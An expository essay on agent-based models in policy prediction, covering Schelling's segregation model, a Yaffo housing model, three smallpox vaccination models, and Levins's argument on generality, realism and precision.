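# The trade-off between realism and generality in agent-based models used for policy prediction

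## Agent-based models and how they are used to predict the effects of policies

An agent-based model (ABM) is a computer simulation of many individuals, called agents, who follow rules and interact. The modeller writes rules only for the agents, and population-level outcomes such as epidemics or traffic jams arise from their behaviour when the program runs. *Agent-based Modelling* (Gallagher and Bryson, 2017) lists uses that include simulating bird flocks, the spread of cancer and crowds in an emergency evacuation. Governments and health agencies use such models to try out a policy on a simulated population before it is tried on a real one.

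### The parts of a model

The older way to model a population is to track totals. In *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science*, Shalizi compares this approach with agent-based modeling, using an epidemic as the example. The aggregate model tracks the number of susceptible people (S), infected people (I) and recovered people (R). At each time step, it moves a × S × I / (S + I + R) people from susceptible to infected, where a is a rate of infection. The agent-based version keeps a separate record for each person. At each step, every agent picks another at random, and a susceptible agent who picks an infected one catches the disease with probability a.

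So far the agents have added only computing time, because the two versions describe the same epidemic. The agents become useful when the modeller gives each one a position, so that people who live close together meet more often, or gives the sick visible symptoms, so that others avoid them. These changes are easy to make when a model represents individuals, but hard when it tracks only totals.

Every ABM has the same basic parts. The agents have attributes, such as age or state of health, and rules that determine what they do in a given situation. The environment is the space or network in which they act. A schedule sets the order of events and, in some models, how much real time one step represents. Parameters are numbers the modeller can adjust, such as the infection probability a. Random draws determine whatever the rules leave to chance. Modellers commonly document these parts in a standard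 format called ODD (Overview, Design concepts and Details), which *The ODD protocol for describing agent-based and other simulation models* (2020) updated.

### One run of Schelling's segregation model

One of the first ABMs, described in *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (Schelling, 1971), could be run without a computer. The economist Thomas Schelling wanted to know how far people's individual choices about their neighbours could separate two groups without anyone organising it. He put two kinds of counter on a board at random and left some squares empty. Each counter is an agent, and its neighbours are the occupants of the eight surrounding squares. An agent is content if at least half of its neighbours are of its own kind. A discontented agent moves to the nearest empty square where it would be content, and the run ends when every agent is content.

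A board of sixteen squares is small enough to follow by hand. The agents take their turns row by row from the top left, and a random draw breaks ties.

```
Start        After move 1    After move 2
X X O O      X X O O         X X O O
X O . O      X . O O         X X O O
. X X O      . X X O         . X . O
X . O .      X . O .         X . O .
```

At the start, three agents are discontented. The O in the second row has six neighbours, only one of them an O, so it moves one square to the right, where four of its seven neighbours are O's. The right-hand X in the third row moves next, because only one of its five neighbours is an X. Two acceptable empty squares are equally near, and the draw sends it to the one the O has just left. The O in the bottom row started with two X's and one O as neighbours. One of those X's has now moved away, so half of its remaining neighbours are O's and it stays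 where it is.

Every agent is content after two moves. The average share of neighbours of the same type has risen from 62 to 79 percent, although no agent required more than 50 percent. If the draw had gone the other way, the O in the bottom row would also have had to move, and the final map would have been different.

Schelling's board had 13 rows, 16 columns and 138 agents. At the start, 43 agents were discontented, and on average about half of an agent's neighbours were of its own kind. When he moved the discontented agents in order from the centre outwards, this share rose to five-sixths for one group and four-fifths for the other, and the number of agents with no neighbours of the other kind rose from 13 to 54. Starting from the top left corner produced even sharper separation. The order of moves changed the particular map considerably but its general character very little. The share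 of like neighbours that agents required had a larger effect, and segregation was slight when that share was only about a third.

Schelling deliberately left out organised discrimination and the sorting of rich from poor, and he warned that his percentages were unlikely to correspond to anything in a real city. Shalizi, who admires the model, goes further in a web note, *The Schelling Model* (2012), denying that it has anything to do with how racial segregation arose in America. The model does show that mild preferences can be enough to produce strong separation, but a council would need much more than that to predict how a new housing estate would affect one district.

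### Adding streets, months and incomes

The geographer Itzhak Benenson and his colleagues built a model of this more detailed kind for Yaffo, a part of Tel Aviv with Jewish and Arab residents. *Agent-Based Modeling* (Benenson, 2004) describes their simulation of who lived where between 1955 and 1995.

The first addition is a real map in place of the board, which requires a record of every building and an estimate of how many households fit into it. The Yaffo model has about 3,000 houses and 30,000 people, according to Tel Aviv University. Benenson calculated each building's capacity from its floor area and number of storeys, assuming that an apartment covers 100 square metres. Two houses count as neighbours if their surrounding plots touch and no main road runs between them. The model uses a map from 1995 for all forty years.

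The next step is to give each turn a length in calendar time. Schelling's turns have none, so nobody can say whether his board would settle in a year or a century. To make one turn stand for a month, a modeller needs to know how often households move. In Yaffo, about 3.5 percent moved in a year, or roughly 0.3 percent a month. The modeller also needs a rule for agents that look for a home and find none. Benenson let such agents leave the area with a monthly probability of 0.1 if Jewish and 0.01 if Arab, because Arab households had about a tenth as much of Tel Aviv open to them.

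Adding income to the model would require a price for every dwelling, an income for every household and a rule for how families weigh the cost of a home against its neighbours. Benenson left income out because the salaries of Jews and Arabs in Yaffo were similar, but noted that a modeller could add it without rewriting the rest of the program. In *From Schelling to Spatially Explicit Modeling* (2009), Benenson, Hatna and Or later studied income in nine Israeli cities and attributed the mixture of rich and poor there to a small share of wealthier households who tolerate poorer neighbours.

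Data on preferences were the hardest to find. Benenson had an exact map of the houses but no direct evidence of what the people in them wanted. He started from indirect evidence and rated each agent's discomfort with a type of house or neighbourhood on a six-level scale from 0 to 0.95. The more uncomfortable an agent is, the more likely it is to look for another home.

### Calibration, validation and repeated runs

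Modellers usually calibrate the parameters they cannot measure directly, which means trying different values and keeping those whose output best matches the observed data. Gallagher and Bryson describe a common method in which the computer runs the model many times with random parameter values and keeps the runs that best match the data. Benenson varied the agents' attitudes and the weight those attitudes carried. The best match came when he cut the discomfort of Arab agents with Jewish neighbourhoods and modern apartment blocks from "high" (0.80) to "low" (0.20). He then ran this version 100 times.

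| Yaffo in 1995 | Observed | Model average | 95% interval from 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arab share of residents (%) | 32.2 | 34.8 | 34.4–35.2 |
| Segregation index (0 = random mix, 1 = full separation) | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.63–0.69 |
| Arab residents living in modern blocks (%) | 18.5 | 15.0 | 12.8–17.2 |
| Jewish residents living in older "oriental" houses (%) | 28.1 | 8.0 | 6.7–9.3 |
| Householders who move in a year (%) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.5–3.9 |

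Benenson calls the correspondence good, which is true for the level of segregation and the rate of moving. But three of the five observed values lie outside the model's interval, and one is more than three times the model's average. The model was run 100 times because the random draws may make a single run unrepresentative. The interval therefore measures how much the results vary by chance within the model. It can't reveal a wrong rule, because the rule would be wrong in the same way in all 100 runs.

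There is a further reason for caution about the rows that do match. Benenson used these same characteristics to choose the parameter values, so the table reports the success of a calibration. Validation means testing a model against data that played no part in building or calibrating it. Shalizi explains why the distinction matters. Write θ for the parameter values and L̂(θ) for the model's error on the data at hand. Then

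L̂(θ) = E[L(θ)] + ε,

where E[L(θ)] is the error to expect on new data and ε is the part due to accidents of this particular sample. A modeller who picks θ to make L̂(θ) small will favour values that really do predict well, and also values that happen to suit the accidents. The error on the calibration data is therefore too flattering as a guide to the next case. The usual remedy is to set some data aside before calibration begins and to test the model on those.

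Many agent-based models never reach the stage of quantitative prediction. *Residential income segregation* (2016) models a housing market in which simulated buyers and sellers set prices, and it reproduces several known links between inequality and segregation. The paper gives quantitative prediction of prices and segregation on new data as the next step.

### Forecasts and policy predictions

A forecast states what will happen, such as how many people will be in hospital in March. A policy prediction compares what would happen if a government adopted a given policy with what would happen under some alternative. For example, it might estimate how many fewer people would be in hospital if children were vaccinated. *Scenario design for infectious disease projections* (Runge, Shea and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes similarly between forecasts, which combine every uncertainty into one statement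 about the future, and scenario projections, which hold only if certain conditions come about.

The second question compares two outcomes, but only one can be observed. The government either vaccinates children or does not, and nobody sees what would have happened in March had it chosen otherwise. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. In a simulation, however, the modeller can run both histories. *Social network analysis and agent-based modeling in social epidemiology* describes simulating a population once as a control, changing a single rule or starting condition, and simulating the same population again.

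*An agent-based model of COVID-19 in the food industry* pairs each run that includes a protective measure with a matching run that doesn't, and takes the difference between the two as the measure's effect. A moderately effective programme of physical distancing prevented about 10 symptomatic infections on average but 45 in one pair of runs, so a manager who saw only the average would not learn how much the benefit depends on chance.

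Both histories still come from the same assumptions, so the comparison is only as reliable as the rules for how people respond to the policy. This is one reason *Agent-Based Modeling in Public Health* advises policy makers to use such results to judge which approach is likely to work best, not to rely on the exact number of lives saved.

Predictions of a policy's effects are hard to check. According to *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, a study of a project that pooled projections from many teams, a projection can be wrong because the model was badly calibrated or because the conditions it assumed did not occur. Forecasting accuracy also doesn't establish whether a model can predict a policy's effects. A model can get the number of patients wrong under each of two policies and still get the difference between them right if the errors cancel.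 It can also forecast well for years under stable conditions, then fail when a new policy changes how people behave.

### Realism, generality and precision

Detail is the number of factors, rules, places, time steps and interactions that a model represents explicitly. The Yaffo model has more detail than Schelling's board. Whether it is also more realistic depends on how faithfully it represents the causes at work in its target, the real system that the modeller wants to describe. A close match with data does not prove realism, because quite different individual rules can produce the same large-scale result, as Conte and Paolucci (2014) point out in *On agent-based modeling and computational social science*.

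Apparent realism is the impression that a model is faithful to reality, which users get from recognisable detail whether or not the model is accurate. A resident of Yaffo who sees her own street in a simulation may trust the simulation more, even though the map contains no information about why her neighbours moved there.

A model's generality is the number of targets it applies to at a fixed standard of accuracy. The standard must be fixed because almost any model applies to everything if a loose enough fit is acceptable. Precision is how narrowly a model specifies its parameter values or predictions, and a precise prediction can be badly wrong. The Yaffo model, for example, predicted that the share of Jewish residents in older houses was between 6.7 and 9.3 percent, but the true figure was 28.1 percent. Predictive reliability is how close a model's predictions come to the truth on cases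 it was not fitted to.

Claims about generality also depend on what counts as the model. A framework is the program with its parameters left open, and a fitted model is the same program with values set for one target. The Yaffo framework could serve for another mixed city with a new map and census data. The fitted model, with its 1995 houses and adjusted Arab and Jewish attitudes, describes Yaffo, and anyone who used those values for another city would have to show that they hold there.

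The biologist Richard Levins argued in 1966 that no model can maximise generality, realism and precision together, a claim that philosophers still dispute. Modellers give up different qualities depending on what a model is for. When a model is meant to inform policy, they need to know when added detail improves predictions of a policy's effects and what drawbacks it brings.

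## Looking realistic versus being reliable in three smallpox models

After the attacks of September 2001, the US government had to plan for a deliberate release of smallpox. The disease kills about 30 percent of the people who catch it and had been extinct in the wild since the 1970s. Planners turned to models rather than rely on historical outbreaks. Ferguson, Keeling and colleagues point out in *Planning for smallpox outbreaks* (2003) that these were an uncertain guide to a modern outbreak, because households, work and travel had all changed since the 1970s.

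The main policy question was whom to vaccinate once the first cases appeared. Under mass vaccination, health workers vaccinate the whole population. Under traced vaccination, also called ring vaccination, they ask each patient for recent contacts and vaccinate only those people. Tracing spares most of the population the side effects of the vaccine, but tracers must work fast because the vaccine has to reach a contact within three or four days of exposure. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, planned to begin with tracing and to vaccinate more widely only if that failed.

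Edward Kaplan, an operations researcher at Yale, argued for mass vaccination. In his lecture slides, *Vaccination Policy in the Large and in the Small(pox!)*, he estimates that the vaccine kills at most one person in a million, or ten people in a city of 10 million. But Ferguson and colleagues warn that vaccinating a whole country could kill more people than an isolated outbreak would.

### From even mixing to a map of Portland

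In *Seven Problems with Massive Simulation Models for Policy Decision-Making* (2017), the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff describes three models that address this choice with very different amounts of detail. Kaplan and two colleagues published the simplest in 2002. It has no agents and tracks totals, like the S, I and R model described earlier. The attack infects 1,000 people in a city of 10 million, where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. The basic reproduction number, R0, is 3, which means that one case infects three people on average while everybody else is still susceptible.

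An infected person passes through four stages. The vaccine works only in the first. The person becomes infectious in the third, and in the fourth scabs appear and the health service isolates the patient. Staff can vaccinate the whole city in ten days. Finding and vaccinating a contact takes four times as many nurse-hours as an ordinary vaccination, so contacts wait in a queue while their first stage runs out. When the response begins on the fifth day after the attack, 560 people die under mass vaccination and 110,000 under tracing.

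In 2006 Donald Burke, Joshua Epstein and their colleagues published an agent-based model of artificial towns with 6,000 or 50,000 inhabitants. Agents live in households of up to seven. Each town has one school and one workplace, and all the towns share a hospital. Each of these places is a grid on which an agent has up to eight neighbours, as on Schelling's board. Each day the agents go to work or school and then return home. They interact with their neighbours ten times at home, seven times at work and fifteen times in hospital, and any interaction with an infectious agent may pass on the disease.

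Burke's team tried three layouts: a single town, a ring of six towns, and a hub with four outlying towns. In all three, tracing and hospital isolation together limited the outbreak to a mean of fewer than 48 cases and 77 days. Also vaccinating 40 or 80 percent of the population reduced the mean to 33 cases. Grüne-Yanoff describes the attack as starting with one infected person, but the published scenarios started with 10 cases in the smaller population and 500 in the larger, so the figure of 48 cannot apply to the larger population.

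The most detailed model, published in 2004 by Stephen Eubank and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, represents Portland, Oregon, with about 1.5 million agents and 181,000 locations. A traffic simulator uses census data to give each agent a daily timetable of the places it enters and leaves. The model represents smallpox as a quantity called load. An infectious agent sheds load into its location every hour, the other agents there absorb it, and an agent whose load passes a threshold becomes infected. Infectious agents withdraw to their homes after about a day.

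| | Kaplan | Burke | Portland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 10 million | 6,000 or 50,000 | about 1.5 million |
| Infected at the start | 1,000 | 10 or 500 | about 1,000 |
| Who meets whom | anyone, with equal chance | neighbours at home, school, work and hospital | people in the same place at the same time |
| Result of mass vaccination | 560 deaths | not tested | 0.39 deaths per initial case |
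| Result of tracing | 110,000 deaths | mean below 48 cases | 0.54 deaths per initial case |

Dividing Kaplan's results by his 1,000 initial cases makes them comparable with Portland's. Under mass vaccination, his model then gives 0.56 deaths per initial case, not far from Portland's 0.39. Nearly all the difference between the models is in tracing, where his gives 110 deaths per initial case, about 200 times Portland's 0.54.

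### Why the models disagree about tracing

The models' differing levels of detail are an obvious explanation for their different results, but the models also differ in other ways that affect tracing. Smallpox usually spreads through close and prolonged contact, so the assumption that people mix evenly is plainly wrong for a city of 10 million. Ferguson and colleagues judge that this assumption biases results towards mass vaccination.

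One assumption concerns when patients become infectious. Kaplan's team assumed that nearly all transmission happens before the rash, when nobody can yet recognise the disease and isolate the patient. So did a team led by Betz Halloran, whose model of a community of 2,000 people has households, neighbourhoods and schools. In a later estimate from a well-observed African epidemic, each case caused 6.9 infections, only 0.16 of them before the rash. With that estimate, Ferguson and colleagues report, isolation and tracing were nearly always the best policy and never much worse than mass vaccination, provided the health service could carry them out. Changing the assumed timing of infectiousness could therefore reverse the policy advice, even if who meets whom in the model stayed the same.

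The assumptions about how well tracing works also differ between the models. In Kaplan's model, contacts wait in a queue, whereas to estimate the best case, Eubank's team chose tracing capacities they called "probably unrealistic". Outside experts disagreed too. William Bicknell of Boston University told Science News, in *Vaccine for All*, that finding and vaccinating the contacts would be "completely impossible". In *Study says mass vaccination far better than targeted response in smallpox attack*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, an expert thought that tracers might reach more people than Kaplan had assumed.

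Population size matters too. Halloran's team found about twice as many deaths under tracing as under mass vaccination, while Kaplan had found 200 times as many. The team attributed this difference to the more structured contacts in their model. Kaplan tested the explanation by running his own model with their inputs while keeping its even mixing. The table gives deaths per 1,000 people when 80 percent of the population, or of the traced contacts, receive the vaccine.

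| Response begins after | Mass: Halloran | Mass: Kaplan | Tracing: Halloran | Tracing: Kaplan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st case | 0.9 | 0.4 | 10.9 | 8.8 |
| 15th case | 9.4 | 6.4 | 19.6 | 12.0 |
| 25th case | 13.7 | 17.8 | 28.2 | 33.9 |

The numbers differ, but mass vaccination does better than tracing in every row of both models, and the gap is again about twofold when the response starts late. According to Kaplan, tracing has to wait for new cases to reveal new contacts, so deaths under tracing grow with the size of the population. Deaths under rapid mass vaccination depend mainly on how many people the attack infects. A community of 2,000 is too small to produce a 200-fold gap.

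A second comparison in the same slides gave a different result. *Toward a Containment Strategy for Smallpox Bioterror* (Cummings, Burke and colleagues, 2002) described a forerunner of the Burke model with two towns and 800 people. Kaplan ran his model at that scale with the same inputs, perfect tracing and no prior immunity. In the agent-based model 6 percent of the population died, compared with 0.6 percent in Kaplan's. A model's structure can therefore greatly change its results even when the inputs match, and here the more detailed model predicted a worse outcome with tracing.

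*Smallpox Models as Policy Tools* (McKenzie, 2004) describes how a US government working group tried to remove such differences by giving three groups of modellers the same attack scenarios, parameter ranges and outcome measures. One group used differential equations, another a simulation with random events and the third an individual-based model. Their preliminary results broadly agreed that prompt, thorough tracing and containment should be effective. This is good evidence that differing assumptions had caused much of the earlier dispute, but weaker evidence that the shared answer is right, because an error in the common parameter ranges would affect all three models.

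### How the target shifts

Grüne-Yanoff calls the Portland model a massive simulation model, meaning that little besides computing power limits its detail. Burke's is an abstract simulation model, whose builders also left things out for the sake of simplicity or transparency. It may seem obvious that a government should prefer the massive one. The reasoning behind that preference, as he reconstructs it, runs roughly as follows:

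1. Users recognise Portland in the model and judge the model realistic.
2. A model that users judge realistic is an accurate representation of its target.
3. Only an accurate representation of the target can give reliable and useful information about policies for that target.
4. The Portland model is therefore a reliable and useful guide to vaccination policy.

In line 2 the target is Portland. In line 3 it has to be cities in general, because national or international bodies usually set epidemic policy and need one that works in every city they are responsible for. Grüne-Yanoff doesn't dispute either premise, but he objects that they don't combine into a valid argument once "target" has changed its meaning. The bed of the Columbia River, the sites of the universities and the public transport network all make the model look more like Portland, but they may have no effect on an epidemic, or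 may affect it in a way that is peculiar to Portland. An abstract model could then represent cities in general more accurately, although it looks less realistic.

The reasoning has another gap even if the target stays the same, because line 3 makes accuracy necessary for useful advice but not sufficient. A model could represent a city's daily movements very well and still fail because its builders misjudged how people would behave during an attack.

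Line 2 is doubtful as well. The census data can place an agent in a building, but smallpox passes most easily between people within about six feet of each other, and Eubank's team had no data on who came that close. They divided buildings into smaller spaces and set the number of occupants using what they admitted were "nothing more than reasonable guesses". Those guesses help determine how many people one patient can infect, but nobody could spot them on a map of Portland.

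The shift of target is the first of Grüne-Yanoff's seven problems with massive models. He describes six more:

- A detailed model needs more measurements, and modellers fill the gaps with guesses.
- A model with more adjustable parameters is more likely to fit the accidents of the calibration data.
- When many mechanisms interact, modellers struggle to work out which of them produced a result.
- No data exist on a smallpox attack or a mass response in a modern city, and the realistic parts of a model can disguise how uncertain those parts are.
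- Some uncertainties have no defensible probability, but massive models encourage people to put precise numbers on them.
- Numerical results fit easily into standard calculations of expected costs and benefits, even when the evidence doesn't justify the numbers.

Grüne-Yanoff doesn't show that all of these risks damaged the Portland model. He didn't compare numerically how well the two agent-based models fit their targets, and he concedes that abstract modellers often choose their parameters haphazardly too. He also approves of how Eubank's team handled one large uncertainty. They didn't know whether infectious people would stay at home, so they ran the model with early withdrawal, late withdrawal and none, and reported each result separately. But he complains that an abstract model needing far fewer resources could have supplied the same kind of comparison.

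### Portland as a typical city

Eubank's team could partly answer the charge that they had modelled the wrong target. They regarded Portland's contact network as "a single instance" of a random process that could produce many others. On this view, Portland is a sample from the class of cities, and the model can inform general policy if Portland is typical of them.

Portland wouldn't have to be typical in every respect. The river matters only if it changes which policy saves more lives, in which case the advice may fail in a city without such a river. Otherwise, including it doesn't harm the prediction, though it may make users too confident. Modelers can find out by running the same framework with data from other cities and checking whether the ranking of policies holds, which a single fitted model can't show, however detailed it is.

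The public advice went further than simulations of one city could support. In HealthDay's *Staying Home Could Contain Smallpox Attack* (2004), Eubank said that the best response to an attack seemed to be to encourage sick people to stay at home. In the Portland simulations, deaths did depend most on when people withdrew, then on the delay in responding, and much less on the choice of vaccination policy. The advice may well hold elsewhere, since keeping infectious people away from others should help in any city, but that reason comes from general knowledge about epidemics, and the map of Portland adds little to it.

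Sometimes the target doesn't shift at all. In October 2002 the federal government asked every US state for its own smallpox plan, according to Kaplan's slides. A model of Oregon's largest city is close to what officials in that state need. *Smallpox outbreak scenarios and reactive intervention protocols* (2026) uses South Korean population data and limits on healthcare capacity to make recommendations for South Korea, and finds mass vaccination essential when the authorities are slow to recognise an outbreak. Modern local data on where people live and travel can also make it safer to apply lessons from historical outbreaks to present-day populations, according to Ferguson and colleagues, although they expect much uncertainty to remain.

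### Whether the artificial towns earned their generality

Burke's model names no city, which makes it look general. But leaving out Portland's river doesn't make a model accurate for Chicago.

The best evidence for its generality is that the three layouts gave similar results, so the arrangement of the towns seems to matter little. But the layouts shared everything else, including the single hospital and the fixed numbers of daily interactions. Grüne-Yanoff notes that Burke's team interpreted these interactions as life at home, at work and in hospital because that seemed plausible. The largest population was 50,000. If Kaplan is right that deaths under tracing grow with population, success at that size is weak evidence of success in a city of several million.

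Grüne-Yanoff overstates his case when he writes that Burke's model made no use of data. The researchers had calibrated its two-town forerunner to historical outbreaks, 49 of them in Europe according to American City & County's *Simulation Examines Effects Of Smallpox Attack*. Those records are evidence about how smallpox spreads between people, but they don't establish that an artificial town with one workplace resembles a modern city. His argument therefore removes one reason to prefer the Portland model but gives no reason to trust Burke's.

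A government may still have good grounds for choosing the simpler model. *KISSing in the Time of COVID-19*, a later article by Grüne-Yanoff, examines modelling at the Public Health Agency of Sweden between February 2020 and May 2021. He interprets the agency's choice as a trade-off between similarity to the target and simplicity. One reason he discusses for making such a trade-off is a lack of information. Early in an epidemic, nobody yet knows many of the details that would make a model resemble the country.

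### Familiar detail and policymakers' trust

Apparent realism matters more if officials notice it. As evidence that they do, Grüne-Yanoff cites the economists Herbert Dawid and Giorgio Fagiolo, who wrote in 2008 that decision makers "might be more willing to trust" detailed simulations with a structure they know. They offered this as a conjecture, without testing it on decision makers. Grüne-Yanoff's earlier *Agent-Based Models as Policy Decision Tools* (2010) warns that detail can create an "illusory familiarity", but supports this with an argument about models rather than observations of the people who use them.

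The modellers presented their work as realistic. The Portland team's Scientific American article, *If Smallpox Strikes Portland*, advertised "virtual plagues in real cities". Epstein and Burke demonstrated the two-town simulation at a briefing, with graphics of the outbreak as it spread. It is unclear from these examples how much such presentation increased anyone's confidence in the models.

Kaplan's experience suggests that a model can persuade without any familiar detail. His paper appeared in July 2002, and that summer he spoke for three hours at the White House and gave a presentation at the CDC. Bicknell called the case for mass vaccination "extremely compelling", and a health department spokesman told Science News that the government was considering the study. In June an advisory committee had approved vaccinating 15,000 health workers. By the end of July the government was planning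 for 500,000, and in the autumn the CDC issued detailed guidelines for mass vaccination.

The threat of war was also speeding up smallpox planning, so the model may not have caused these changes. But senior officials did consider it, even though it had no streets, schools or households. Its simplicity may have helped, since Kaplan could explain in one sentence that tracing might fail because it can't move faster than the epidemic that reveals the contacts.

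An experiment could separate the effects of display and content. Researchers would show officials one model's predicted deaths, with and without a map of their own city, and ask how far they would rely on the predictions. If the map raised their trust, the increase would be due to apparent realism, because the map would not make the predictions more accurate. Another group could see the map with a list of the parameters that the modellers had guessed.

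McKenzie hoped that publishing every assumption would guard against what he called "garbage in, gospel out". In a supplement to their paper, Eubank's team published their guesses about how many people share a room, but an official who saw only the simulated city would not have known about them.

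## Levins's argument that no model can maximise generality, realism and precision

In the mid-1960s, population genetics and population ecology were merging. To keep their mathematics manageable, geneticists usually assumed a constant environment, while ecologists let the environment vary but treated all members of a species as genetically alike. A model for the combined field would have to follow genes, ages, several species and a changing environment at the same time. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) asked how biologists should deal with such a system, and much of the later debate about realism and generality starts from that paper.

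### Objections to copying nature in full

The obvious method, which Levins called "brute force", is to write down an equation for everything that matters. He imagined about 100 simultaneous differential equations with hundreds of parameters. Biologists would measure the parameters, solve the equations and compare the answers with nature. He had three objections:

- There are too many parameters to measure. Some are only vaguely defined, and many would take a lifetime each.
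- Nobody can solve the equations on paper, and they are too much for even good computers.
- The solution, if anyone found it, would be such a tangle of parameters that it would mean nothing to us.

Faster computers have answered much of the objection about solving the equations. An agent-based model needs no solution on paper because it runs as a program, and the Portland model ran with 1.5 million agents. Computing power has done less to answer the other two objections. Eubank's team, for example, still had to guess how many people share a room. A large simulation also produces numbers without an explanation, so the modeller needs many more runs to find out what caused them.

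Biologists therefore have to simplify, and for Levins the right simplification depends on the question. The founders of population genetics knew that environments change, but they left this out of their models because they wanted to know whether weak natural selection could account for evolution. If the strength of selection varies between 0.001 and 0.01, the outcome lies between the outcomes for those two constant values, so including the variation would have complicated their models without changing the answer. By 1966 biologists were asking how changing environments affect a species, so they could no longer treat the environment as constant. Similarly, a model without schools may be good enough for estimating how fast a disease spreads, but it can't predict the effect of closing schools.

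### Giving up one aim for the other two

Levins wrote that manageable models that maximise generality, realism and precision would be desirable, "but this cannot be done". He described three strategies that biologists had adopted instead.

Fishery biologists gave up generality. They kept only the parameters that govern the short-term behaviour of one organism, measured them fairly accurately and computed precise predictions for particular situations. The Portland model was built with similar aims.

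Physicists who had moved into biology gave up realism. Their predator-prey equations leave out time lags, the physical condition of the animals and the effect of crowding on a species' own growth. The physicists hoped that many errors would cancel, and that any mismatch with nature would suggest what to add. Kaplan's model of an evenly mixed city of 10 million belongs to this tradition.

Levins and his colleague Robert MacArthur gave up precision. Their models specify only that one quantity rises or falls with another, or that a curve bends upwards or downwards. The predictions are also comparative, for example between tropical and temperate species. Levins thought that numerical results mattered only for testing hypotheses. A health ministry ordering vaccine needs the numbers themselves, but many policy questions are comparative. A model can correctly show that mass vaccination saves more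 lives than tracing even if its death tolls are badly wrong.

### Comparing models with different simplifications

The result of any simplified model may come from its simplifications. Levins proposed studying the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify everything else differently. He called a result a robust theorem if all the models led to something similar, and wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Philosophers now call this method robustness analysis.

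Levins's main example is the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve broad niches, meaning that they can live in a wide range of conditions. In an invented illustration, a specialist leaves 1.6 offspring in wet conditions and 0.4 in dry ones, while a generalist leaves 0.9 in both. If each animal meets both conditions equally often during its life, the specialist averages 1.0 and does better than the generalist. If one generation lives in wet conditions and the next in dry ones, the specialist's line is multiplied by 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 over the two generations and the generalist's by 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the generalist does better. A population that keeps equal numbers of wet and dry specialists averages 1.0 in every generation and does better than either.

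This version has only two environments. Levins's second model has a continuous range of environments and fixes the total fitness that a population can spread across them. Both models show which population would be best, but not that evolution would move towards it. Levins therefore added a third model, with one gene in two variants, and all three supported the theorem.

He also gave an example of a theorem that fails the test. In a standard equation for population growth,

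dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K,

x is the size of the population, r its maximum rate of growth and K the number that the environment can support. Biologists had derived from it that species with a high r have smaller populations on average. The reason is that in this equation a high r speeds up not only recovery but also the crash when a population exceeds K. Nobody had intended r to mean that. Levins pointed out that the result can reverse if outside predators remove animals at a rate px. The population then settles at x = K(1 − p/r), which is larger when r is higher.

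### Orzack and Sober's nested models

Levins did not define generality, realism or precision. Orzack and Sober (1993) supplied definitions in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building* to test his claim. In their terms, one model is more general than another if it applies to more real systems, and more realistic if it includes more independent variables known to have an effect. A model is precise if it makes point predictions, which are single values instead of ranges. Realism in this sense is close to what modellers call detail, except that the variables must be known to matter.

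Their counterexample uses two equations for the growth of a population of size N:

dN/dt = rN

dN/dt = rN + αN²

In the first equation, the population grows at the same rate however crowded it becomes. The second adds a term for crowding, which slows growth when α is negative. Setting α to zero turns the second equation into the first, so the simple model is a special case of the detailed one. The detailed model therefore describes every population that the simple one does, and crowded populations as well. It is more realistic by their definition and loses no generality. Once the parameters have numerical values, both equations give point predictions, so the detailed model loses no precision either.

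Orzack and Sober also had a practical worry that if models had different aims, each could be judged only by its own standards, and choosing between them would be a matter of taste. They wanted scientists to judge competing models by their assumptions and fit to the data.

Plutynski (2006), in *Strategies of Model Building in Population Genetics*, agrees that taste should not decide, but denies that Levins's view implies that it should. One of her examples is the geneticist Motoo Kimura's calculation for mutations that neither help nor harm. In a population of N individuals with two copies of each gene, 2Nu such mutations arise per generation, where u is the mutation rate. Each has a 1/(2N) chance of eventually spreading to the whole population, so the rate at which they do so is 2Nu × 1/(2N) = u, whatever the population size. Hardly any mutation meets the assumptions exactly, but geneticists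 use the result as a baseline and suspect natural selection when real genes depart from it.

An unrealistic model used in this way doesn't compete with a realistic one. Kaplan did something similar when he ran his evenly mixed model with the inputs of Halloran's structured community, to see how much difference the structure made.

### Whether the limits are logical or practical

Levins replied in *A Response to Orzack and Sober* (1993) that he had never denied that a change could improve a model in all three respects, only that all three could be at their maximum together. He pictured the available models as points on a graph with generality on one axis and realism on the other. Almost any change to a poor model near the origin improves both. Fewer changes do so closer to the outer boundary, and on the boundary any gain in one reduces the other. Nested models that improve in every respect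 are points inside the boundary.

This answers the counterexample, but it gives a modeller little guidance, because Levins didn't measure where the boundary lies or show its shape. He put the burden of proof on anyone who thinks a single model could be best on both axes. A government's epidemic model may be well inside the boundary, in which case added detail could improve it on both.

Levins also objected to treating zero as just another value of α. If r is positive and α is exactly zero, the population grows forever. With r = 0.1 and α = −0.000001, it stops growing at 100,000. Biologists therefore test whether α differs from zero, not whether it differs from an arbitrary value such as −0.017. A scientist must also look for each extra factor, think about it and perhaps control it in an experiment, even if it turns out to have no effect. Orzack and Sober are still right that the larger equation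 logically contains the smaller one. The objection concerns the work of using the larger equation, including obtaining the data needed to fit its extra parameter.

Adding an independent variable is only one way to make a model more realistic. Levins listed four others and gave his view of how each affects generality and precision. The table adds agent-based examples to his list.

| Change | Levins's example | A similar change to an agent-based model | Generality | Precision |
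|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add variables that affect one another | predators or food species | household incomes and house prices | unclear | unclear |
| Add a link between existing variables | plants whose abundance attracts the predators of plant-eaters | healthy agents avoid agents with symptoms | falls | unclear |
| Relax a simplifying assumption | selection is no longer constant | agents no longer all want the same share of like neighbours | rises | falls |
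| Restrict what the model is for | unlimited growth, but only for bacteria in their phase of rapid growth | the model is used only for Yaffo | falls | rises |

So "adding realism" has no single effect on generality. Relaxing an assumption can even increase both.

Extra detail sometimes makes a model less realistic. A model of plants can use one variable for all the nutrients they need. If the modeller replaces it with variables for zinc and magnesium, the model leaves out nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium, and so implies that they matter less. Similarly, a "contacts" variable in an epidemic model covers every meeting between people. If the modeller replaces it with a town that has only homes, a school, a workplace and a hospital, the model leaves out meetings in shops and on buses.

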